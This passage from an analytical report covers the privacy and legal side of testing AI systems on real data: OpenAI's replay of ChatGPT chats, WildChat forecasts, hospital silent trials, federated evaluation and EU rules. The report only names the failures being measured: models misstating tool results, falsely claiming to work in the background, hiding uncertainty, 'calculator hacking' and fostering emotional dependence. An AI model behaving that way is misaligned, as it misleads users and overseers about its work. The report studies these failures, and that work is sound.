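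OpenAI therefore still has to pass the compatibility test, or show that replay belongs to a purpose stated at the start. Its case is fairly strong, since it is testing the next version of the same product, needs to keep only a failure rate from the test, and has given users an easy way to refuse. Someone who accepts that their chats may be used to train a model is unlikely to be surprised that they are also used for testing.

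The weak point is that OpenAI explains the setting almost entirely as a choice about training. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* does mention that it may use information for "ongoing evaluation", but users deciding whether to leave the setting on are unlikely to read that page. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* says that after an opt-out "new conversations will not be used to train our models". Read literally, this would let OpenAI keep testing on opted-out users' chats. The researchers excluded those users anyway, but OpenAI doesn't promise this in the notice. It could fix this by adding a sentence about testing to the settings menu.

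The opt-out also does not cover conversations from before the user changed the setting. To stop further use of those, a European user has to delete them or send OpenAI an objection under Article 21 of the GDPR, which normally covers old chats too. If a user rates an answer with a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may use the whole conversation for training even after an opt-out. OpenAI says it removes deleted chats within 30 days, unless it has already de-identified them and separated them from the account. If a de-identified chat still points to a person, the right to erasure still applies, but OpenAI may no longer be able to find the chat.

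### Sensitive subjects and other people's details

Under European law, the legally weakest part of the method is testing for problems that involve sensitive data. Some of OpenAI's 20 categories do this, including self-harm, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and answers that reinforce delusions, mania or paranoia. To count such answers, a grader has to identify conversations with people who may be ill, and each label it attaches is a new record about their health. Article 9 of the GDPR allows this only under an exception, and a user leaving a default setting unchanged does not count as one.

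A developer could reply that leaving these conversations out would be irresponsible because bad answers do the most harm in them. That is a good reason to test on these subjects but a weaker reason to replay private chats about them. For GPT-5.4, replay's forecasts for all three categories were slightly worse than assuming that the previous rates would hold. For example, replay forecast 11 answers per 100,000 that encouraged emotional dependence, when the previous rate was 13 and the actual rate turned out to be 32. One release isn't conclusive, but a company that wants to rely on necessity here needs better evidence.

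OpenAI also searches past conversations for failures. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using models to find chats in which the user's mood gets worse, again only where settings allow, and then to judge whether ChatGPT caused the change. Such chats were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models. The method finds faults that no one thought to test for, but it also involves software inferring people's emotional states, which they are unlikely to expect when they ask for help.

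Sheahan's paraphrased examples show how often other people appear in such chats. One user wanted help to make a girl cry, and another wanted a message pleading with someone for a gift card. Neither the girl nor the message's possible recipient can opt out through an account setting. Removing names helps protect them, but someone who knows the people involved might still recognise the story.

### What regulators have decided so far

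In 2024, a taskforce of European regulators examining ChatGPT accepted that OpenAI could try to rely on legitimate interests to train on people's conversations, but insisted on a careful balancing of interests, as the law firm Ashurst summarises. Users must be "clearly and demonstrably informed" about that use, according to GRIP's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*. The taskforce also said that OpenAI may not make users responsible for keeping personal data out of their prompts, as The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT* reports. So a company can't defend a replay by arguing that users should have left other people's personal data out of their conversations.

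Italy's regulator went further and announced a EUR 15 million fine in December 2024, partly because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on users' data without first identifying an adequate legal basis (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024)). A Rome court annulled the decision on 18 March 2026, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine* (2026). The court ruled only on whether the Italian authority had jurisdiction, not on whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR (PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*). The case therefore gives no guidance on using personal data for training or testing.

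Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead authority for many of the large technology companies with European headquarters there. On 4 December 2026 it said that it had obtained commitments from several unnamed companies not to train models on private emails and messages that AI agents can reach. The *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) calls such training a serious intrusion that does not comply with the GDPR. One concern is for people who write to a user without knowing that an agent reads their messages.

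The statement covers only training. A replay is less intrusive because it leaves nothing in the model's weights. But if a developer replayed sessions from an agent connected to someone's inbox, the test copy would contain emails from people who never used the service. Those people would be as unaware of the test as of the training. A company planning such a test should expect the regulator to ask about these people.

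A developer can also consult the regulator first. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes voluntary discussions with companies before they launch products, which let the regulator influence a design before any processing starts. These discussions help a careful developer, but they may settle questions about testing without producing a published decision that others can follow.

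### Conversations that volunteers donated

Researchers can also replay conversations that people have agreed to publish. WildChat is a public set of a million chats from April 2023 to May 2024. Users got free access to ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, after expressly agreeing to the collection and release of their de-identified conversations.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 of these chats through five OpenAI models and compared the failure rates with those in live use. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of about three on average, and 95 per cent of them were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the real rate. A forecast of 10 failures per 100,000 answers could therefore mean a real rate of anywhere from about 1 to 110.

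The WildChat conversations were two to three years old, about two-thirds of them contained no more than two user messages, and 3 per cent consisted of a single greeting. They still triggered calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, although no model in the original chats had behaved that way. Williams and colleagues also used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better on a given failure, and were right 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

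The forecasts were much worse for six kinds of failure that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as misstating tool results or falsely claiming to work in the background. They report errors about 37 times larger for these than for the rest. That is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 across all eight forms of misaligned behaviour, including these six. A few extreme misses, or a different way of averaging, probably explain much of the discrepancy. WildChat also did significantly worse on these failures on a second measure, which allows for chance in small counts, so the finding that the forecasts were worse is credible even if the 37-fold figure is not.

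Some failures show up mainly in a model's private reasoning, which outsiders also can't see because companies do not publish it. Without that reasoning, the average error rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but it roughly tripled for answers that conceal uncertainty.

Consent does not solve every privacy problem with WildChat. Volunteers could consent for themselves but not for the people they wrote about. They also can't delete copies of the data that strangers have already downloaded.

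### How much accuracy the private chats buy

Williams and colleagues give the fairest comparison of the two sources. For the three models they tested with both, forecasts were off by an average factor of 1.75 with recent private chats and 2.44 with the public WildChat data, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. If a developer forecasts 10 failures per 100,000 answers, errors of that size would put the real rate between about 6 and 18 with private chats, and between 4 and 24 with WildChat.

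Whether using private chats meets the GDPR's necessity requirement depends on how accurate an estimate the developer needs for the decision at hand. A developer who wants to know whether a failure rate is closer to 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000 can start with public chats from WildChat. A developer who will delay a release if a failure becomes twice as common needs a more accurate estimate, though even estimates from replayed private chats are typically off by a factor of 1.5. Public chats are a poor substitute for private ones when testing agents, because they contain almost no tool use.

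Invented conversations may be enough for ranking models. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four laboratories and had GPT-5.4 judge the answers. Eleven of those models also had published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models on entirely synthetic conversations, and the two methods agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that both rankings may just reflect each model's general quality. An OpenAI judge may also favour OpenAI's models. A second judge gave almost the same ranking, but it was an OpenAI model too.

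OpenAI could show that WildChat gave roughly the right failure rates only because it had the rates from at least 200,000 private conversations for each model. Another company can't know whether a public substitute works for its own service until it has made the same comparison with its own users' conversations. But it could do this once, repeat it when usage changes, and rely on the substitute in between, which would require far fewer people's conversations than a full replay before every release.

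Most firms have no public dataset that resembles their customers' messages. A telecoms firm could build a small dataset of its own by asking customers, at the end of a chat, whether it may keep the conversation to test future assistants. The customers who agreed would not be typical, but WildChat's volunteers were not typical either, and their old chats still gave usable estimates for ordinary conversation. The firm could measure the remaining bias by comparing the volunteers' chats with one small random sample.

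### What other laboratories disclose

Other laboratories have disclosed much less about testing on user chats. Anthropic and Mistral cite legitimate interests in their privacy policies as a ground for processing personal data, and Meta does so for training its Llama models, as the law firm Philip Lee noted in 2024. Users can't learn from such a general reference whether a company replays their conversations, how many it uses or how long it keeps them.

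Laboratories also can't compare their methods directly, because they can't share private conversations. Williams and colleagues urge other laboratories to measure how well public chats predict their own models' failures. A laboratory could do this without releasing any conversations by publishing only two failure rates for each kind of fault, one from WildChat and one from its own users.

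## Testing inside the live service or a supervised environment

A developer can also test a model where people's records are already held. It can run the model in the background of the live service, send it to several organisations that return only scores, or work in a secure environment that a public authority supervises. These methods avoid leaving a separate test copy on the developer's server, but they all still use personal data.

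### Silent trials

In a silent trial, a new system runs on live cases, but the people deciding those cases do not see its output. Researchers also call this shadow evaluation (McCradden, London and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence in context*, 2025). A hospital testing a sepsis model, for example, would connect it to live blood tests and vital signs, store its alerts in a separate log, and later compare those alerts with which patients developed sepsis.

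In a silent trial, the model has to handle late laboratory results and missing values just as it would in use. A silent trial also avoids a problem with systems already in service. If a nurse acts on a correct alert and prevents sepsis, the alert looks like a false alarm. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which successful models appeared to get worse for this reason.

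The hospital avoids making a bulk copy, but the privacy gain is limited because the log holds a new prediction about every patient's health, and staff have to link each prediction to what happened later. In Europe, the hospital still needs a legal ground and an exception that allows it to use health data. In the United States, HIPAA's distinction between health care operations and research still applies.

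Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) summarises a review of silent trials around the world, which found that they varied widely in how they were run and what they measured. Some trials used measures with no clinical value, and others were reported without details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. No formal guidelines for silent trials exist. Melissa McCradden, who co-wrote the review, wants them to become mandatory before hospitals adopt AI tools.

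El Arab and colleagues looked more broadly at how medical AI performs after development and found only 18 studies that met their criteria, a few of them silent trials. Models that did well on old data often did worse later, though one model stayed stable in a study where the researchers withheld its output from clinicians. The studies were too few and too varied to show how often models fail.

### A kidney model that flagged every patient

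The Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto ran a silent trial of a model that reads ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicts which have a blockage that will need surgery. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports the results. The score in the table runs from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect).

| Test | Score | Blocked kidneys caught | Other kidneys correctly cleared |
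|---|---|---|---|
| Random fifth of the original images | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial, August to December 2020 | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Same images after a format change | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Second silent trial, retrained model | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

In the first silent trial, the model flagged every kidney as blocked. The new patients were younger and more of their blockages were on the right side, so the team gave the model each child's age and the side of the kidney, which raised the score only to 0.51. The main cause of the failure was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and converting the new ones to JPEG restored most of the performance.

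The score of 0.84 is not an independent result, because the team had used those images to find the fault. That made the images validation data in the AI Act's terms, and the team then added them to the training data. Only the second silent trial, on 202 patients, tested the repaired model independently. Its figure of 99 per cent is based on 75 scans from 28 children, and the model still wrongly flagged almost half of the unblocked kidneys.

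A replay of recent images would probably have exposed the same fault if engineers had taken them straight from the hospital's system, but with the silent trial nobody had to remember to do that.

### Cancer notes in Boston

*An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that searches clinic notes for side effects of cancer immunotherapy. On 263 old notes, the system's F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, was 0.92 for detecting current side effects. In a three-month silent trial on 884 new notes, it scored 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones.

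The two tests did not measure quite the same thing, because the live scores combine three judgements: whether there was a side effect, whether the clinician blamed the drug, and how certain the clinician was. Much of the drop is probably still real, even if different ways of averaging account for some of it, because the system had scored 0.92 or 0.93 on each of these judgements for current side effects in the old notes. The researchers attribute the drop to newer note templates and a wider range of cases.

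The model cost about two cents per note, or roughly $18.50 for the whole trial. Human reviewers did most of the work, because they had to establish the right answers for all 884 notes. A silent trial can therefore expose patients' notes to as many extra readers as a test copy does.

### Whether to tell patients

The Boston ethics boards waived consent because the research posed minimal risk and changed nobody's care. In England, an NHS trust approved a silent trial of AI for chest X-rays as a service evaluation, according to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*. In the United States, such studies typically qualify for a faster ethics review, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*. Patients may therefore never learn that a trial took place.

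Most of the debate about disclosure concerns AI that influences treatment. *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* (Hatherley, 2024) argues that clinicians have no such duty, and that requiring disclosure could help people avoid accountability when they misuse these systems. *Ethical standards for AI clinical trials*, from the AIM research programme at Harvard and Mass General Brigham, argues that patients must at least be told if a trial may affect clinical decisions, even when an ethics board has waived consent. Neither argument fits a silent trial well, because no clinician acts on the output. There is no treatment decision to disclose and no blame to shift, so the case for telling patients depends on the use of their data.

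Patients seem to want to be told when AI is used in their care. For *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 members of hospital patient councils in the United States. On a five-point scale, the members rated informing all patients about AI in their care at 4.48, but a right to opt out at only 3.33. Nearly all were white and most had degrees, so they are a poor guide to patients in general. In *Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*, a survey at one centre, most patients wanted to be informed and to be able to opt out. Participants in *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* disagreed about consent, but worried more when their information might go to third parties.

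In the EU, the GDPR requires a hospital to tell patients about a new purpose before using their data for it. This is easier in a silent trial than in a test on last year's records, because the hospital is still admitting the patients. A notice at admission that names any outside company would address most of the concerns in these studies. Asking each patient for consent would add little protection and could skew the results.

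The hospital also has to decide what to do if the log contains a warning that clinicians missed. Staff at the English trust reviewed anonymised X-ray results afterwards, which protects privacy but means that a reviewer who sees a missed tumour can't call the patient back. A hospital could give one clinician outside the trial the key that links the images to patients, and decide in advance which findings justify using it.

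### Sending the model to the data

In federated evaluation, a developer sends its model to each organisation that holds data and gets back only the scores. Suppose a vendor wants to test its sepsis model at ten hospitals. The hospitals first agree on a data format, a definition of sepsis and a scoring program, and each converts its own records. The vendor packages the model with all the software it needs, and each hospital runs the package on its own machines, preferably with no internet connection. The scoring program compares the model's alerts with the confirmed cases. Each hospital checks its scores before releasing them to the vendor, which combines them.

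The Federated Tumor Segmentation challenge did this in 2022 with models that outline brain tumours on scans. It used MedPerf, an open platform from the industry consortium MLCommons, to run 41 models at 32 institutions on six continents. Zenk and colleagues reported in *Nature Communications* in 2025 that the models generalised well on average, but some failed badly on data from particular institutions. A single test set from a few hospitals could easily have missed those failures.

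Accuracy scores alone can reveal something about one patient. Suppose a hospital tests models on 200 patients, 14 of whom had sepsis. A dishonest vendor sends a model that always answers "no sepsis", which is right for 186 patients, or 93 per cent. It then sends a second model that differs only in answering "sepsis" for any 93-year-old woman admitted on 27 February. If there is one such patient and she had sepsis, the score rises to 93.5 per cent. If she did not, it falls to 92.5 per cent. If the score stays the same, no such patient was in the test.

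Hospitals can defend against this by inspecting the model, limiting the number of runs, rounding scores and refusing to report on small groups. They can also add random noise, as in differential privacy, but the noise distorts small samples most. The small hospitals and groups that a vendor most needs to check are therefore the hardest to report on safely.

Federated evaluation also requires the vendor to hand over a working copy of its model, and companies that offer their models only online won't do that. The Boston team ran downloadable models on its own servers, but those models performed worse than OpenAI's, so the team sent the notes to OpenAI through a connection its hospitals had approved under HIPAA.

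### The European Health Data Space

Regulation (EU) 2025/327, which creates the European Health Data Space, will let developers test on health records without having to persuade each hospital to share them. Article 53 allows health data to be reused for scientific research in health or care, among other purposes. This research expressly includes training, testing and evaluating algorithms, including those in medical devices and AI systems, and must aim to benefit patients, health professionals or other end users. Article 54 forbids uses such as advertising and decisions that harm the people in the data.

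A vendor that wanted to test its sepsis model would go through these steps:

1. It finds suitable datasets in a public catalogue.
2. It applies to a health data access body, a public authority in each member state, and states its purpose, the data it needs, the period and its safeguards. It must explain why anonymous data would not be enough if it wants pseudonymised records.
3. The access body decides within three months of receiving a complete application, and may take three more.
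4. The hospitals supply the data to the access body within three months, which the body may also extend by three.
5. The access body normally makes the data available within two more months, in a secure processing environment where it controls and logs access.
6. The vendor runs its model there and may download only non-personal results, such as failure rates.

The vendor must publish its results within 18 months of finishing, and the access body must delete the data within six months after the permit expires. These rules apply from 26 March 2029, and from 26 March 2031 for some kinds of data, including genetic data.

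People may opt out of this reuse at any time without giving a reason, although national law can override an opt-out for certain public-interest purposes. The smallest providers do not have to supply data unless their country requires it. If many patients opt out, or most family doctors work in very small practices, a test in the secure environment will be less informative about those patients and practices.

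### Reusing data in a regulatory sandbox

Article 57 of the AI Act requires each member state to have at least one AI regulatory sandbox, a programme in which developers build and test a system for a limited time under an authority's supervision. The July 2026 amendments, in force since 27 July according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, moved the deadline for having a sandbox from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027. They also authorise an EU-level sandbox run by the European Commission's AI Office, with priority for smaller companies (CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*).

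Some countries set up sandboxes early. Spain chose 12 high-risk systems for a pilot sandbox in April 2025. Denmark opened an AI sandbox in 2024, run jointly by its data-protection authority and its digital agency, and Norway's data-protection authority has run one since 2021. The early Nordic sandboxes mainly offer legal advice, which can be unfavourable to a project. For example, Norway's welfare agency wanted to predict how long people would stay on sick leave. The sandbox work showed a clearer legal basis for using such a model than for developing it on past cases.

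Article 59 goes further than advice. It allows developers in a sandbox to reuse personal data that somebody lawfully collected for another purpose. Recital 140 links this permission to the GDPR's rules on new purposes and on sensitive data, so a developer who qualifies has a legal answer to both. The conditions, as Osborne Clarke reproduces them, all apply:

- The system safeguards a substantial public interest in health or public safety, the environment, sustainable energy, transport and critical infrastructure, or public services.
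- The data are necessary to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and anonymised, synthetic or other non-personal data would not be enough.
- The developer monitors for high risks to people and can stop the processing.
- The data stay in an isolated environment that the developer controls and only authorised people can enter.
- The developer shares the original data only as data-protection law allows, and no personal data created in the sandbox leave it.
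- The processing leads to no decision affecting the people in the data and does not limit their rights.
- The developer secures the data and deletes them when its participation or the retention period ends.
- It keeps logs for as long as it takes part and documents how it trained and tested the system.
- The authority publishes a short summary of the project, except for sensitive law-enforcement data.

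The second condition excludes most commercial testing. A telecoms firm's help-desk assistant is not normally a high-risk system, so the firm could not use Article 59. A hospital developing a high-risk diagnostic tool might qualify. Article 4a, which permits some bias testing on sensitive data, does not require a sandbox.

A developer that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith will not be fined under the AI Act. The same protection covers GDPR fines only if the data-protection authority took an active part in supervising the project and gave guidance. A developer should therefore involve that authority before loading any data. The developer remains liable for any damage it causes.

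### Real-world testing with consent

Articles 60 and 61 cover pre-release tests of high-risk systems on real people outside a sandbox. They apply to uses such as hiring and credit scoring and, as amended, to AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws. The provider must submit a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority, which has 30 days to respond. If it does not, the provider may go ahead, unless national law requires express approval. The provider must also register the test.

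A test may last up to six months and may be extended once for up to six more. Qualified people must oversee it, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Serious incidents must be reported to the authority.

Under Article 61, each person must freely give informed consent before taking part. The provider has to explain the purpose, the expected duration, how to have a decision reversed, and the right to refuse or withdraw without giving a reason. People who withdraw can have their personal data deleted. A job applicant's consent is free only if refusing carries no risk, so the employer would need to offer the ordinary process to anyone who declined.

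It is unclear whether these rules cover a silent trial. An employer that runs a new ranking tool on live applications, without showing recruiters the rankings, is testing it in real conditions. But the rules seem to be written for systems that affect somebody, since a right to reverse a system's decisions means little if nobody uses them. The exception for law enforcement suggests that a trial is not exempt just because it is silent. Police may test without consent only where asking for it would prevent the test, the test has no negative effect on the people concerned, and the police delete those people's data afterwards. If the Act exempted all silent trials, that exception would be largely unnecessary. A cautious provider would ask the authority whether the rules apply to its trial.

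The delay to the rest of the Act makes this odder. The July amendments postponed the obligations for high-risk uses such as hiring by 16 months and those for AI in regulated products by 12, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Until December 2027, a company that puts a hiring tool straight into service seems to face fewer duties under the Act than one that tests it on applicants first.

### Delay, dependence and failures that nobody can inspect

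A silent trial can only run as fast as new cases arrive. The hospital in the earlier example, with 20,000 admissions a year, would need more than four months to collect 500 sepsis cases. Replaying last year's records could test the system on the same number in an afternoon. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fault that affects 3 patients in 100,000, the hospital would have to run the trial for five years. The European Health Data Space avoids the wait for new cases but requires permission, which could take about eight months under the standard time limits and 14 with both extensions.

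A silent trial also does not test how staff use the system. El Arab and colleagues mention a probable case of automation bias, in which a person trusts a system's wrong answer. This cannot happen when the answer is hidden, so testing for it requires a trial in which clinicians see the output.

Each method also makes the developer depend on whoever holds the data. A hospital decides which vendors to admit, how carefully to label cases and when to run the model. If one hospital defines sepsis differently from the other nine, the vendor may mistake the difference for a fault in its model.

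The most serious drawback is that a developer may learn that its model fails without learning why. If the Toronto hospital had returned only a score of 0.50 to an outside vendor, the vendor might have spent months retraining the model on younger children. The team found the real cause because it could look at the images and see that they were different. In a secure processing environment, the developer can examine pseudonymised records but can't take any away to work on. In federated evaluation, it sees no records.

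Data holders can reduce this problem by examining the failures with their own staff. A hospital's staff could look at 20 missed cases and tell the vendor that 15 had a blood test recorded in different units. The vendor could then invent records with the same fault, correct the model and send it back. This works if the hospital has staff with the time and skill to find the pattern, but small hospitals often don't.
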